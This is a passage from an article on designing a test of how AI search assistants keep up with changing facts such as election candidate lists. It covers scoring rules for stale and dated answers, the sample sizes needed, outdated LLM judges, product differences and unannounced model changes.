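The stale-answer rate is 30 per cent, the false-denial rate is 10 per cent and 40 per cent of the answers are right. The total score is 2 out of a possible 10. A marker using an answer key from 30 March would have accepted the two stale lists and the dated one, and rejected all four right answers.

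The weights are a matter of judgement, so researchers should publish the counts as well. Existing tests differ in how they treat cautious answers. Under SealQA's marking instructions, a hedged answer passes only if it includes everything in the key and contradicts none of it, so the dated answer would probably fail. Zeng and colleagues' rules require a system to say that the information isn't available when neither its memory nor its documents contain it.

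An outdated answer that gives a date should get half marks only if the statement was true on that date and the log shows no newer relevant page among the results. Otherwise, an assistant could get half marks by attaching last year's date to everything. A dated answer that is still true would get full marks, so accurately dating its evidence would not lower an assistant's score.

The last measure is delay, the time from the publication of a change until at least 90 per cent of answers are right. A single day's result is unreliable because an assistant can reach that threshold by chance. One that is right 80 per cent of the time would reach it on 38 per cent of days if tested with ten answers a day, and on 12 per cent of days with 30. The rule could therefore use all 30 answers and require the assistant to reach the threshold three days in a row, counting the delay to the first of those days.

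If the share of right answers after Baker's withdrawal was 40 per cent on 8 April, 70 per cent on 9 April and above 90 per cent from 10 to 12 April, the delay would be four days. If the assistant hadn't reached 90 per cent on Baker's entry when Clark filed, the researchers would record that delay as at least 15 days.

### How many answers the test needs

To compare two stale-answer rates p₁ and p₂, the usual estimate of the number of independent answers per system is

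n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 sets an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one.

| Rates to tell apart | Independent answers per system |
|---|---|
| 30% and 15% | about 120 |
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 6% and 3% | about 750 |
| 6% and 5% | about 8,200 |

The important word is "independent". Thirty answers about one race on one day are likely to rest on the same few pages, and so are the next day's. If ρ is the correlation between answers about the same race and each race supplies m answers, telling 6 from 3 per cent takes about

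750 × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ m)

races. With an invented but plausible ρ of 0.3, that means 278 races with 10 answers each or 236 with 50. No amount of repetition brings the number below 225, and asking about a single race thousands of times is worth only about three independent answers. Putting the same questions to both systems should lower these numbers somewhat, because some races will be hard for both.

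The test could therefore have two parts. A daily panel of ten races, with 30 answers per race each day for 60 days, would measure delays and show how errors develop. A broad panel of 236 races, with 50 answers per race spread over the days after changes, would compare the assistants' overall rates. GPT-5.5 cost 17.5 cents per answer in the ISD test. At that rate, the daily panel would cost about $3,150 per assistant and the broad panel about $2,100. Building and checking the timelines for so many races would probably cost far more.

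A Swiss federal election, with 26 cantons, is too small for the broad panel, but a US House election, with 435 districts, would be large enough.

### When the judge is out of date

Marking tens of thousands of answers by hand is impractical, so most of these tests use a language model as a judge. The judge also has a knowledge cutoff. If its training ended before Friedrich Merz became German chancellor, it may mark his name wrong and accept Olaf Scholz. In October 2024, the FreshLLMs page still recommended gpt-4-1106-preview as the judge for FreshQA because it had agreed slightly better with people than a newer version in a small comparison. Anyone who followed that advice today would be using a judge several generations old to mark facts from 2026.

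Giving the judge the answer key reduces the risk but may not remove it, since models sometimes override text that conflicts with their memory. Hu and colleagues also instruct the judge marking FreshQA not to replace the reference answers with newer facts. This keeps the marking consistent, but the judge must then follow the key even when its answers are out of date.

For the election test, the judge could match each answer to an entry in the timeline, or to "none of these", and note any date the answer gives, but it shouldn't decide what is true. A simple program would then compare the entry with the time of the question to work out whether the answer was stale. Researchers could also add answers whose labels they already know, including some with surprising but correct names, to check whether the judge labels them correctly.

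Even a good judge model makes too many mistakes to detect small differences reliably. Ahmed and colleagues' judge agreed with people's final labels on 92.5 per cent of 200 answers. A second model from another family agreed with it almost perfectly on 840 medical answers, but two models can have the same outdated information. The two human annotators also found the task difficult, and initially agreed on only 76 per cent of the labels.

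Suppose that a judge catches 90 per cent of stale answers and wrongly labels 3 per cent of the others stale. True rates of 6 and 3 per cent would appear as 8.2 and 5.6 per cent. The gap shrinks, and the number of independent answers needed to detect it rises from about 750 to about 1,480. Having a person check every answer that the judge calls stale would remove most of the false alarms. At these rates, the person would check fewer than one answer in ten.

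### Products, dates and disputes

The same model can behave very differently in different products. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with their own search software and with each company's search service for developers. GPT-5.2 scored 74 per cent with the researchers' software and 90 per cent with OpenAI's service, while Claude fell from 82 per cent to 40 per cent with Anthropic's. The researchers could only speculate about the reasons, and the services had different limits on searching. A result from an API is therefore weak evidence about a consumer app. The election test could use APIs to ask many questions and collect logs, then repeat a few hundred of the questions in the apps to see whether the rates are similar.

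Companies can also change a model, its instructions or its search index without announcing it. Control questions whose answers don't change would help reveal this. Wang and colleagues' data include something similar, 29 questions whose answers were the same on 14 and 16 September. Between those dates, three models lost six, three and five right answers on these questions and gained none. Random variation alone would probably have produced some gains, so the search results or tools may have got worse. The page-fetching tool was unavailable during the runs on 15 September. Without the controls, a researcher might have blamed such losses on changing facts.

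Questions can also reveal the date. Suzgun and colleagues began theirs with phrases such as "Today is February 10, 2026", and many in *OKBench* start with "As of" and a date. Wang and colleagues' software rejects any question that contains a calendar date, but their instructions to the model still include one. Supplying the date can hide an assistant's confusion about the year. The election test should leave dates out of the questions and, when using an API, run half of them with the date in the system prompt and half without. Comparing the rates of stale answers would show how much including the date helps.

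A date in a question can also make it ambiguous. Li and colleagues' reviewers rejected a question that asked when Pope Francis entered the hospital "as of March 22, 2025". A reader can't tell what that phrase adds, because the date of a past admission doesn't change.

Sometimes the truth is in dispute. An election office may disqualify a candidate on Monday, a court may restore the candidacy on Thursday, and a higher court may reverse that a week later. Researchers should mark such a period as contested in the timeline, exclude it from the stale-answer rate, and separately count how many answers mention the dispute. They should write these rules before candidate filing opens, because if they decide what counted as true after reading the answers, their choice could favour one assistant.
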